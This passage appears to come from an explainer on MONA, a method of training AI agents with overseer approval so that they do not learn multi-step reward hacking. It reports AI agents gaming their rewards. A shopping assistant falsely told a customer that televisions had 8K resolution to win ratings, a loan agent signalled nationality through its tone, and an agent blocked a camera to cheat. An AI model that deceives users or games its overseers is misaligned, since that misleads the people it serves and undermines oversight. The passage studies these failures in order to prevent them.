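| Approval, expecting no fix to follow | 0.1 | 0 | skip |
| Approval, believing that blind fixes never work | 0.9 | 0 | ask |

Asking is right here because it adds 0.6, but the overseer in the last row approves it for the wrong reason. If the penalty were 0.7, the overseer's approval would still teach the agent to ask, even though asking would then do more harm than good.

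The credits in the approval rows don't need to sum to the observed outcome. Suppose the overseer gives the question 0.6, and the last turn gets 1 if the phone works and 0 if it doesn't. The credits then sum to 1.6 after a success and 0.6 after a failure. The question gets 0.6 either way because the overseer judged it before knowing the result.

Approval in MONA resembles the potentials in reward shaping. When training counts later rewards, a mistaken potential cancels out by the end of the conversation. MONA doesn't count later rewards, so a mistaken approval directly changes what the agent learns.

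Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy. If the approval equals what an expert would achieve from that point on, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But suppose an expert could solve only 60% of problems after hearing the answer to the question, while the agent could solve 90%. The expert would value the question at 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the agent would learn not to ask because the penalty for asking is larger, at 0.4.

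The overseer doesn't have to be perfect. In the camera environment, random errors in its approval made the agent less reliable when the agent considered only one step. Letting the agent count rewards a few steps ahead restored good performance without leading it to block the camera, as long as it didn't look too far ahead.

A more serious problem is that the agent's own words can change the forecast. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers who did not yet know whether a product met their needs. Satisfaction rose during training, but the actual value of the purchases fell below zero. One assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When customers saw a simulated result of their purchase before rating, satisfaction and actual value both rose.

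This seems to contradict MONA's rule that approval should not depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested that rule by having a fixed copy of the model make decisions from the loan summaries and using the resulting reward as approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, this time to the fixed copy.

The two findings are compatible because a different part of the process was unreliable in each. The shopping assistant distorted the customer's forecast, and simulating the purchase exposed the error. In the loan task, the final score rewarded discrimination, so showing it to the overseer made the problem worse. The choice between forecasts and outcomes depends on which the agent can corrupt more easily.

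Farquhar and colleagues rank forms of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest relies on how the overseer would complete the task, and the riskiest recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. CollabLLM would fall near the risky end because it rewards each reply based on simulated conversations that the agent itself continues, though its short horizon limits how far ahead the agent can prepare a deception. High satisfaction in the user study doesn't rule out manipulation, since manipulated users may be satisfied too.

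Heath tried to replace the ideal overseer in the camera environment with trained classifiers. Approval was the predicted probability of the intended behaviour minus that of cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Brief training may explain much of the gap, since that run lasted 1,536 steps and the original experiment lasted about a million. The classifiers also had to learn what cheating looks like from examples, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise it.
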